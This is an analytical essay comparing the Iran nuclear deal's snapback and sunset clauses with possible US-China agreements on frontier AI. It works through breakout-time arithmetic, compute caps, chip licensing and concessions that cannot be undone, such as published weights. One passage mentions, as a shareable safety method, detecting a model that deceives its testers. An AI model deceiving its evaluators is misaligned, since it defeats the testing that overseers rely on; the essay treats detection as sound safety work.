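# Snapback and Sunset Clauses in the Iran Nuclear Deal as a Model for Reversible AI Agreements

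## The Iran nuclear deal and the state of AI agreements

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection of it. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended many of the trade and financial sanctions that had cut Iran off from much of the world economy. The United Nations Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015 in Resolution 2231.

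The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) did not trust one another, and they wrote the deal accordingly. Under a procedure called snapback, suspended UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Many of the limits on Iran also had sunset clauses, which ended them on fixed dates. Both devices are relevant to international AI agreements, whose parties would also be rivals unwilling to give up something they could not get back. Little published work applies the JCPOA directly to AI, so anyone comparing them has to work mostly from the two cases themselves.

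### Why enrichment worried other states

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form of the metal that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90. Centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast, raise the share slightly as the gas passes through each machine. The same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material, and enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel takes more than half the work of enriching it to weapons grade. A country with many centrifuges and a large stock of reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than it would seem from the percentages, and it may have broken no rule.

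Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and its government has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful. Iran's delegate told the Security Council in July 2015 that nobody had ever presented proof to the contrary. Other governments pointed to Iran's record with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, the Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010 in response to the programme and Iran's failure to comply with an IAEA investigation into past, undeclared nuclear work. Their central demand was that Iran stop enriching uranium.

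The JCPOA lengthened Iran's breakout time, though it did not settle the argument about Iran's intentions. Breakout time is how long a party would need, once it stops complying, to reach the outcome the agreement exists to prevent, which for Iran was having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration put it at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. The increase came from cuts to Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reports that Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the Council that Iran would have two thirds fewer centrifuges and 98 percent less enriched uranium, shrinking a stock large enough for ten weapons to a fraction of what one requires. Iran also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and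 to hold no more than 300 kilograms of the product.

### Sanctions, the veto and the inspectors

Iran wanted relief from three kinds of sanctions, and the differences between them explain much of what happened later.

UN Security Council sanctions bind every member state. Four of the Council's six resolutions on Iran contained sanctions. The first of these four, in December 2006, barred the supply of listed nuclear and missile goods to Iran and froze the assets of people and firms in its nuclear programme. By June 2010 the Council had also banned selling Iran tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons.

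National sanctions rest on a state's own law, and the government that imposes them can lift or restore them without anyone else's approval. The European Union, acting as a bloc, had the same control over its embargo on Iranian oil. The United States had the longest list of sanctions and did not offer to lift them all. On the day the Council endorsed the deal, Power told it that Washington would keep its sanctions over terrorism and human rights.

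Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state places on foreign firms for dealing with a country it has sanctioned. A refinery in India has no duty to obey American law on trade with Iran, but if it could lose access to American banks and dollar payments by buying Iranian oil, it will usually stop buying. The United States provided most of its relief under the JCPOA by suspending these penalties, and largely kept its ban on Americans' own trade with Iran. This gave the United States great power over the whole exchange, because European governments could permit their companies to trade with Iran but could not make that trade safe for a company that also needed the American market.

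A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs votes in favour from nine of its fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five were parties to the JCPOA, but their sympathies differed. If Iran had cheated, Western governments seeking new sanctions in the ordinary way would have needed Russia and China not to veto them. The drafters of snapback avoided this problem by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back.

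The IAEA established the facts, so neither side had to take the other's word for the state of the centrifuges. Governments decided on penalties. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council asked the agency's Director General to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted and to report regularly. The order of events also mattered. Iran reduced its programme first, and the UN sanctions ended only after the agency confirmed the reductions on 16 January 2016.

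The exchange lasted a little over two years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback and failed, because nearly all the other members of the Council held that a state that had left the deal could no longer use the mechanism. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The Arms Control Association dates the return of the UN sanctions to 28 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and the Council was still divided over whether the restored sanctions had legal force. Russia and China deny that they do.

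### What an AI agreement might limit

Governments negotiating over AI would mostly be thinking of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models have no single ingredient that inspectors could weigh the way they weigh uranium. Negotiators could set a limit at several points between the hardware and the finished product.

One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Training means running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. A common estimate of the total is

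training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of those internal numbers and D the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion internal numbers and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Legislators already use such figures: the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, which makes it convenient for a rule. The weakness is that methods improve. Developers learn to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a ceiling that stays at the same number constrains them less each year.

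Chips are easier to see, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised processors that very few companies can make. Nvidia's H200 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 30,000 such chips for about 96 days. Negotiators could cap the number of chips a party holds, require their registration or control their sale. Of everything on the list, chips are the most like centrifuges, because they are physical machines that are hard to make and that inspectors can count. The resemblance is limited, since the same chips also serve customers and run scientific simulations, and a user can rent them from another country over a network.

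An agreement might also cover the release of models. Model weights are the internal numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can copy them. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access can later withdraw the service, but if it publishes them for download, it cannot call the copies back. A rule on release could forbid publishing models above some level of ability, or require tests first. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes the second kind of rule, with talks between the United States and China on what developers must do before they release a system.

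Limits on research are the hardest to write. Parties might agree not to pursue certain training methods, or not to let AI systems design their successors without human supervision. But an inspector would have trouble telling a forbidden experiment from ordinary work on the same computers, and people who make a discovery keep the knowledge.

Iran's government ran its own nuclear programme, but companies train most frontier AI models. "Major AI developer" can therefore mean a company that trains such models or a state with the capacity to have them trained. Only the state can join a treaty, and it then has to bind its companies through domestic law.

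### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have no binding limit on frontier AI, only recent and modest arrangements for discussing it. The talks began within trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson as saying on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's economic consultations. Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington, and when it ended both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that at the same summit both governments said Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

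*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side, and they differ slightly. The American version schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026". The American version also calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. These differences are small in a press announcement, but in an agreement with automatic penalties, a mismatched date or definition could decide whether a breach had occurred.

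The incident channel is just as vague. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The most specific public agenda came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese commentary account that cited people close to the negotiations. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the two sides first define a major risk and a serious loss of control over a model, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what follows if it fails to. A consequence for failing to report would be a first step towards enforcement, but so far it is only a commentator's suggestion.

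American aims were narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

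It is unclear whether the November session took place. A Caixin caption on 24 November still listed it as scheduled for that month. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the two governments' accounts of the meeting differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Bessent's account from a television interview the next day. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then said in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which covers far less. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military use. The idea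 has a precedent, since Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But on this evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is an American official's description of a conversation, with no procedure for checking it.

There was no agreement on chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those on Chinese firms renting computing power in data centres abroad. The licences are the nearest thing to sanctions relief in the relationship, because the United States grants access to something China could use and can take it away. But the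 United States does so on its own authority, and China has not promised to limit its AI development in return.

A real bargain would join the two. China might accept a ceiling on training compute in exchange for chips, or both countries might accept the same ceiling. Each government would want to know in advance what it could do if the other secretly trained a larger model or announced that it was leaving. The parties to the JCPOA faced both problems when one member left and another exceeded its limits, and they had written the text partly to deal with such cases. Anyone drafting an AI agreement faces the same question of whether a limit or a concession can return automatically when a party cheats or leaves.

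## Sorting commitments by whether they can be undone

A drafter who wants a reversible agreement can start by listing what each side gives, then ask how quickly and fully that side could take it back. A promise not to switch on a machine can end within a day. Uranium that has been shipped abroad takes years to replace, and nobody can take back what another country has learned. The JCPOA included commitments of all three kinds, and its nuclear terms are exact enough to estimate roughly how long most of them would take to reverse.

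### What Iran gave up

In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. The deal let it keep 6,104, all of the oldest type. EEAS's *Annex I*, the EU diplomatic service's copy of the nuclear terms, allows 5,060 of them to enrich at Natanz, the main plant, and leaves 1,044 at Fordow, where Iran could no longer enrich. Iran had to store the remaining centrifuges and their pipework in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring, but did not have to destroy them.

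Iran removed the centrifuges quickly. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* cites an analysis of the inspectors' figures in which Iran took out 4,112 of the older machines in the first weeks, about 147 a day. Iran gave up little in these early steps because none of the machines had been enriching, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* notes. At the same pace, Iran could carry the roughly 13,000 stored machines back in about three months, but it would then need more time to connect and test them. The Tower, an advocacy magazine, quoted a warning that Iran could reinstall any centrifuges it did not destroy and bring its breakout time far below a year.

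The enriched uranium was harder to replace. The White House put Iran's stock at about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in April 2015, and the deal allowed 300. On 28 December 2015 a ship left for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched material. *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia* (Sanger and Kramer, 2015) reported that the shipment was technically a swap, in which Iran received natural uranium, some of it from Kazakhstan. Iran therefore still had raw material but lost the enrichment work it had done. With 5,060 centrifuges, it would need roughly six to eight years to make 10 tonnes again, which made this its slowest concession to reverse.

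The 3.67 percent ceiling on enrichment was among the fastest commitments to undo, because it governed only how operators ran machines they already had. Majidyar (2017), in *Top Iranian Nuclear Official*, reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, claimed Fordow could be producing 20 percent uranium within five days. Salehi was responding to American threats to leave the deal, so he had reason to sound ready, and a plant that has just started making 20 percent uranium is still far from having a useful quantity of it. But the deal had left centrifuges in place at Fordow, so a restart within days or weeks was believable.

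Iran was also building a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium, the other bomb material, for one or two weapons a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. In what looked like the deal's most permanent step, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that the vessel was unusable. Three years later Salehi disclosed that Iran had bought spare tubes to replace the ones it had filled. According to Radio Farda's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* (2019), he said the spares would let Iran "quickly revert to the previous position" and that only he and the Supreme Leader had known about them. The inspectors had done their job correctly, but the clause they were checking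 covered only the existing vessel, not spare parts.

Iran could also withdraw some of the inspectors' access. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work, but only provisionally. Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, pointed out that Iran could stop by notifying the agency once the JCPOA no longer applied. Inspectors would keep what they had learned, but they would have great difficulty reconstructing what happened after they lost access, so a gap in monitoring does lasting damage even if they later regain access.

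### How the deal lengthened breakout time

American officials summed up these measures in a single figure, the breakout time. One bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. As an approximation,

breakout time ≈ enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment work the centrifuges do per year

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 4,800 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 1,350 from a large stock of reactor fuel. Iran's oldest centrifuges each did about 0.8 SWU a year. The 10,200 machines running before the deal could therefore have made that amount from reactor fuel in about two months, in line with the official estimate of two to three.

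The deal changed both the amount of enrichment work Iran would need to do and how fast it could do it. The permitted 300 kilograms of reactor-grade gas would yield less than 7 of the 25 kilograms needed, and Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. That raises the work needed to about 3,900 SWU, while 5,060 centrifuges can do only about 4,050 SWU a year. Iran would therefore need a little under twelve months, close to the official figure of at least a year.

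Neither change would have been enough alone. By the same arithmetic, halving the machines would have given a breakout time of about four months, and removing the uranium nearly six. USIP's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal* quotes John Kerry, then the American secretary of state, as saying that the shipment to Russia by itself more than tripled the breakout time, which roughly matches the calculation. Most of the year came from putting equipment in storage and sending material out of the country. The 3.67 percent ceiling added less delay because Iran could abandon it quickly.

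The figure leaves out the work of turning uranium into a weapon, and it assumes that Iran would use plants the inspectors knew about. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret one. It also cites a State Department official who said the figure had been useful for structuring the negotiations and for "selling" the deal politically. The figure's practical purpose was to give other governments time to respond. A year is long enough to confirm a breach, argue about it and restore sanctions, but two months may not be.

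### What nobody could take back

The other side's concessions divide in a similar way. In August 2015 Adam Szubin, a senior US Treasury official, told a Senate committee that Washington could restore its sanctions in days. The *Written Testimony of Adam J. Szubin* adds that business done before snapback was safe, but any later transaction could bring penalties, even under a contract signed earlier.

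This rule made signed contracts easy to undo, but the companies and their customers bore the losses. The American withdrawal in 2018 halted about $40 billion of aircraft sales by Boeing and Airbus, according to Fortune's *Trump's Iran Deal Exit Halts Historic, $40 Billion Boeing, Airbus Deals* (2018). Boeing had not delivered any aircraft, its spokesman said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Boeing Aborts 2 Large Contracts with Iran*. An aircraft order lasts only while its export licence is valid. An airliner already delivered to Tehran would have stayed there, though its maker could have stopped sending parts.

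Money was harder to recover. Szubin put the Iranian central bank's foreign assets at $100 billion to $125 billion, of which Iran could freely use a little more than $50 billion. The rest was in bad loans or committed to projects such as those with China. The Jewish Journal (2016) reported similar figures from an American official after the deal took effect, with about $100 billion released and $50 billion of it already tied up. Restored sanctions could block whatever Iran had left in foreign banks and stop it earning more, but they could not retrieve what it had spent. The deal also did not give back the oil revenue Iran had lost to sanctions since 2012, which Szubin put at about $160 billion.

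Knowledge was the hardest thing to undo. The JCPOA let Iran keep testing several advanced centrifuge models in small numbers, on condition that it mixed the enriched and depleted uranium back together afterwards. The tests therefore left no stockpile, but the engineers kept what they learned. They learned much more after Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019 and ran advanced machines in larger numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials later judged that even a full return to the JCPOA's limits would leave breakout time at less than a year, because Iran now knew how to operate better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* had warned that the one-year breakout time might become impossible to restore.

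### The same test applied to AI

No government has yet made and then reversed a concession under an AI agreement, so the times in the table below are estimates based on how the technology works. "Developer" here means a company, and "state" means the government that would sign the agreement.

| Concession | Who gives it | Time to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | A state, on behalf of its developers | Days to start a larger run, then weeks or months to finish it | The delay already gained, and any better methods found in the meantime |
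| Paused training run | A developer, usually on its state's orders | Hours or days with the saved model and the chips at hand; months if the run must start again | Time lost to rivals |
| Chips sold abroad | The selling state, through export licences | Days to stop new sales; no practical way to recover chips already delivered | Several years of use, and every model trained on them |
| Access to a hosted model | The developer that runs it | Minutes | The answers users saved, which can help train other models |
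| Published model weights | The developer | Impossible | All copies, including versions that users have modified |
| Shared safety methods | Either side's developers or public institutes | Impossible | The knowledge, which the giver usually wants the other side to keep |
| Published algorithms | Developers and researchers | Impossible | Cheaper training for everyone, including under a compute cap |

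A paused training run is the closest AI equivalent to a centrifuge in storage. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault, and they could use the same copies to resume after a political pause. A negotiator who wanted a firmer concession might ask the developer to delete them. The developer would then have to repeat months of computing, much as Iran would have had to enrich its uranium again. But a deletion is far harder to verify than the shipment of uranium to Russia, which an inspector could weigh. Iran managed to hide a set of reactor tubes, and a second copy of a model would be much easier to hide because it fits on a few disks.

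A chip sale can be cancelled before delivery, like the aircraft contracts, but is hard to reverse afterwards, like the release of money. A seller can revoke a licence at once, but a buyer who has already installed 50,000 processors can keep using them unless the seller built in a way to disable them. The seller can deliver in small batches so that it risks only one at a time, as the JCPOA provided for with reactor fuel. Iran needed uranium enriched to 20 percent for a research reactor in Tehran, and the other parties promised to supply it if Iran could not buy it commercially. Under the EEAS's text, they would send about 5 kilograms at a time, each batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had mixed the last one with aluminium or made it into fuel. An AI agreement could release chips in the same way, with each batch sent only after proof that the previous one was in a registered data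 centre and doing permitted work.

Access to a hosted model is the easiest benefit to withdraw, so it is a natural one to offer in exchange for a limit that is also easy to abandon. The developer can cut a customer off in minutes. But access is not perfectly reversible, because a customer that has collected the model's answers in bulk keeps them and can train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

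Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It lists DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, among the models already above that limit, and their developers have published the weights of both. The treaty could stop anyone from training a successor at that scale, but copies of both models would remain on computers all over the world.

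Sharing a safety method cannot be undone, but this is mostly an advantage. If one country's researchers find a better way to detect a model that deceives its testers, the country loses little when a rival adopts it, and the benefit remains even if the agreement collapses. Such methods are therefore a good first thing to share between governments that do not trust each other. However, some techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, so the parties would have to decide which methods to share one by one.

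Re-imposing a rule does not restore the situation that existed under it. Suppose two states suspend a compute cap for a year and one of them trains a much stronger model. That state will still have the model after the cap returns, and can use it to write software, run experiments or help design the next one without another large training run. The restored cap then constrains the state that waited more than the state that went ahead. Iran's gains from a breach were at least slow and partly physical, and other states could still demand that it give up uranium and centrifuges. If they demanded that a state delete a model, they could not be sure it had complied.

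The parties to an agreement should therefore be careful about which limits they relax, and in what order. If relaxing a limit leads to a published model, snapback cannot undo the publication, so the parties need their assurances beforehand. They can relax a limit on a trial basis when the result is a service contract or a chip that has not yet been delivered.

### How far control of hardware helps

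Control over hardware would still limit what a party can do with an AI capability it already has. The most capable systems depend on chips and data centres, which are large, expensive and hard to conceal. Even a state with stolen or downloaded weights needs many processors to run a strong model for millions of users, or as thousands of agents at once.

Scher and colleagues build their proposal on this dependence. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them, locate existing ones, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI work) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40 percent efficiency, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins, but only 18 days to pass 10²² FLOP, above which the proposal requires approval. A small hidden cluster could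 therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but it would be a very slow way to build a large model.

The reply is weaker for a party that already has its data centres. Building a data centre can take years, but repurposing one can take days, because the chips that serve customers can also train models. A state that has accepted a cap on training while keeping 100,000 H200-class chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. This breakout time is shorter than Iran's was before the deal. To extend it to a year, the state would have to keep only about 8,000 such chips free for use and put the rest in storage or under supervision that reliably detects training. Iran could store thousands of idle centrifuges at little cost, but AI companies rarely have that many idle chips and would lose business with each one they put away.

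Better algorithms also weaken the hardware limit, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research too. If, for example, the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, then three years later the five-year project on 16 chips would take about seven and a half months. Any steady improvement shortens the warning time, so a cap that gives a year's warning when the parties sign may later give only a few months, even if nobody violates it. The JCPOA had a milder version of this problem, since Iran's permitted research was making better centrifuges possible while the limits on the old ones stayed the same.

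Hardware control is most useful for preventing new frontier models and limiting how widely existing ones are used. It does little to restrict a model that already runs on modest equipment. Drafters who rely on it would need to count the chips each party can quickly switch to training, as the JCPOA counted installed centrifuges. They would also need to recalculate the breakout time whenever methods improve.

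## Writing the trigger: how UN snapback works

A concession that a government can reverse in days still needs a rule about who may reverse it and on what grounds. The JCPOA's rule for UN sanctions is in paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal and paragraphs 10 to 15 of the resolution that endorsed it, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which has the JCPOA attached. Mallard and Sabet (2021), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, point out that the deal was a political agreement, not a treaty. But the Council adopted the core of the snapback procedure under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which empowers it to order sanctions, so that part was binding on every member state.

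### From complaint to notification

A complaint went first to the Joint Commission, a committee with one representative from each of the seven states in the deal and one from the European Union. The commission had 15 days to settle the matter. After that, any participant could pass the complaint to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Either the accuser or the accused could also ask for an advisory board, which could work alongside the ministers or replace them. The board would have three members, one appointed by each side and one independent. It had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider it.

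From then on, the accuser decided alone. If it was still dissatisfied and judged the problem to be "significant non-performance", which neither text defines, it could stop carrying out some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. Paragraph 11 of the resolution required only that the notifying state believe the problem was that serious. The IAEA would report what it had found in Iran, but no inspector, judge or majority had to agree that the findings amounted to a serious breach.

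The two texts set different requirements for a valid notification. Paragraph 37 of the JCPOA calls for a description of the accuser's good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps. Paragraph 11 of the resolution has no such condition, and paragraph 10 only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's own procedures. A state could therefore argue that it was free to skip the first 35 days. The United States made roughly this argument in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), claiming that the resolution set no other conditions on the states it named. One sentence stating whether the earlier steps were compulsory would have settled the point.

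Paragraph 10 lists the seven states and the European Union as the JCPOA participants. Only a "participant State" could notify the Council, so the EU could not, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025). Israel, Saudi Arabia, the IAEA and Council members outside the deal could not start the process either. The text did not specify whether a state that had left the deal still counted as a participant, which caused a serious dispute later.

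### Thirty days in the Security Council

The notification started a 30-day period in which any member of the Council could submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If none did so within ten days, the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly, had to submit one and put it to a vote within the 30 days. This duty guaranteed Iran's supporters a vote. They could gain nothing by preventing one, because the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution before the period ended.

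The Council also said it intended to take into account the views of the states involved and any opinion from the advisory board, but it did not oblige itself to follow either. Under paragraph 13, the notifying state, but not Iran, could stop the process by telling the Council before the deadline that the parties had resolved the issue.

If the draft failed, all the provisions of the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, "in the same manner as they applied before". Under this wording, snapback would restore the arms embargo and the missile restrictions even after the end dates the resolution had set for them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. It would also revive the Council's order that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, leaving Iran under stricter rules than those of the JCPOA.

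Snapback would also close the procurement channel, through which states sought approval to sell Iran nuclear-related goods. The Council kept a few exemptions in paragraph 24. Other states could still help Iran export surplus enriched uranium or rebuild the Arak reactor to the safer design, presumably because stopping that work would have made the programme more dangerous.

The drafters were less thorough about administration. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention*, observed that the resolution did not specify what would happen to the committee that ran the old sanctions, or to its panel of experts. They presumed that the committee would return along with the resolution that created it, and thought a new panel was likely. Restored sanctions need staff to maintain the lists and investigate evasion, and a government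 sympathetic to the sanctioned state can obstruct their appointment long after losing the vote.

A government that relies on its own statute to restore sanctions has to keep the statute in force while it suspends the penalties. In July 2015 Senator Bob Menendez pressed the US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, about an American sanctions law due to expire in 2016. "If you're going to snap back, you've got to snap back to something," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear deal has dueling sanctions 'snapbacks'*. At the UN, paragraph 12 dealt with the problem by naming the old resolutions and ordering their return.

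### Why one permanent member was enough

Because the Council voted on continuing the relief, its supporters, rather than its opponents, needed nine votes and no veto. The table shows four hypothetical votes of the fifteen members, the first under the ordinary procedure.

| Draft before the Council | Votes in favour | Permanent members against | Fate of the draft | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
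| Restore sanctions (ordinary procedure) | 13 | Russia and China | Fails | Stay lifted |
| Continue relief (snapback) | 14 | France | Fails | Return |
| Continue relief (snapback) | 8 | None; 7 members abstain | Fails | Return |
| Continue relief (snapback) | 9 | None; 6 members abstain | Passes | Stay lifted |

In the second row, France restores the sanctions against the wishes of every other member. Lew told the US House of Representatives in July 2015 that the United States could "effectively force" the return of the sanctions because preventing snapback took an affirmative vote. The third row shows that any seven members could also bring the sanctions back without a veto, by abstaining. Sievers and Daws thought this gave the elected members some importance in a process designed around the permanent five. In the real vote on 19 September 2025, the draft to continue relief received only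 four votes, so it would have failed even if nobody had held a veto (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*).

A state could thus start snapback without being able to complete it on its own. Germany could notify the Council, but it has no permanent seat and so could not veto the draft. Unless France, Britain or the United States did so, Germany would have had to hope that the draft fell short of nine votes.

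John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected that snapback set a precedent for bypassing the vetoes of all five permanent members, including the United States. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, answered that each of the five could have vetoed Resolution 2231 itself, and that any later resolution with a similar clause would almost certainly need their consent too. They also found a modest precedent in some UN sanctions committees, where a decision took effect unless all the members agreed to reject it. Their answer seems right, and it means that an AI agreement could use the Council for snapback only if all five, including the United States and China, accepted the clause at the start. The Council also stated in paragraph 27 of the resolution that the JCPOA should not set precedents for any other state. Negotiators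 could still copy the mechanism, but a government that opposed it could cite that paragraph.

### Counting the days

The procedure took 65 days if every stage ran its full length and nobody agreed to an extension. The dates below assume a complaint on 1 March.

| Step | Day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser complains to the Joint Commission | 0 | 1 March |
| The Commission's time ends; the ministers, the advisory board or both take over | 15 | 16 March |
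| The ministers and the board run out of time | 30 | 31 March |
| The Commission finishes considering the board's opinion; the accuser notifies the Security Council | 35 | 5 April |
| The members' time to table a draft ends; the president must now do so | 45 | 15 April |
| Last day for the vote; the sanctions return at midnight | 65 | 5 May |

Diplomats gave Reuters the same total when the deal was announced, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran sanctions to snap back if it violates nuclear deal diplomats say*. Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, described a 60-day process. He may have been rounding, or he may have left out the five days for the advisory board's opinion because requesting one was optional.

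The participants could extend the first two stages by consensus for as long as they liked. If they had given the Commission and the ministers an extra 30 days each, the total would have been 125 days. They could not extend the board's 15 days, the Commission's final five or the Council's 30. Because extensions needed consensus, Iran could not use them to delay an accuser that wanted to proceed.

But the accuser could wait. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained about Iran on 14 January 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the process was extended on 23 January, then indefinitely on 4 February. The three countries did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025, and the sanctions came back 2,083 days after the first complaint. Mallard and Sabet conclude that both sides used the early stages mostly to signal dissatisfaction, although they allow that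 the mechanism may have given everyone time to cool off.

### Speed, and who could accuse

The 65 days should be compared with Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb. American officials estimated this at two to three months before the deal, so Iran could have made the material at about the time the sanctions returned. With a breakout time of a year, the other states would have had some 300 days left for the sanctions to work. Inspecting a suspected secret site would have left less time. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, told the same House hearing that inspectors would get into a disputed location within 24 days, which brings the total to 89 days, not counting the time needed to analyse samples. An AI agreement may not have such a margin. The 29-day training run calculated earlier for a state with 100,000 chips would end before the foreign ministers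 had finished their discussion.

Western governments wanted to be able to restore sanctions without anyone blocking them. Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, said in May 2015 that this must not depend on Russian or Chinese support. *US aims to make Iran nuclear deal immune to Russian Chinese veto* (The Moscow Times, 2015) connected her position with the two countries' vetoes over Syria. Her Russian counterpart, Vitaly Churkin, replied that there could be "no automaticity, none whatsoever" (Sherman, *Russia Rejects Immediate Sanctions 'Snap-Back' Should Iran Break Nuclear Deal*). Russia, China and Iran wanted assurances that Washington could not force the sanctions back by itself, according to *Six world powers agree on Iran 'snapback'*, a Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor. They thought Washington was more likely to do so if a Republican won the presidency in 2016.

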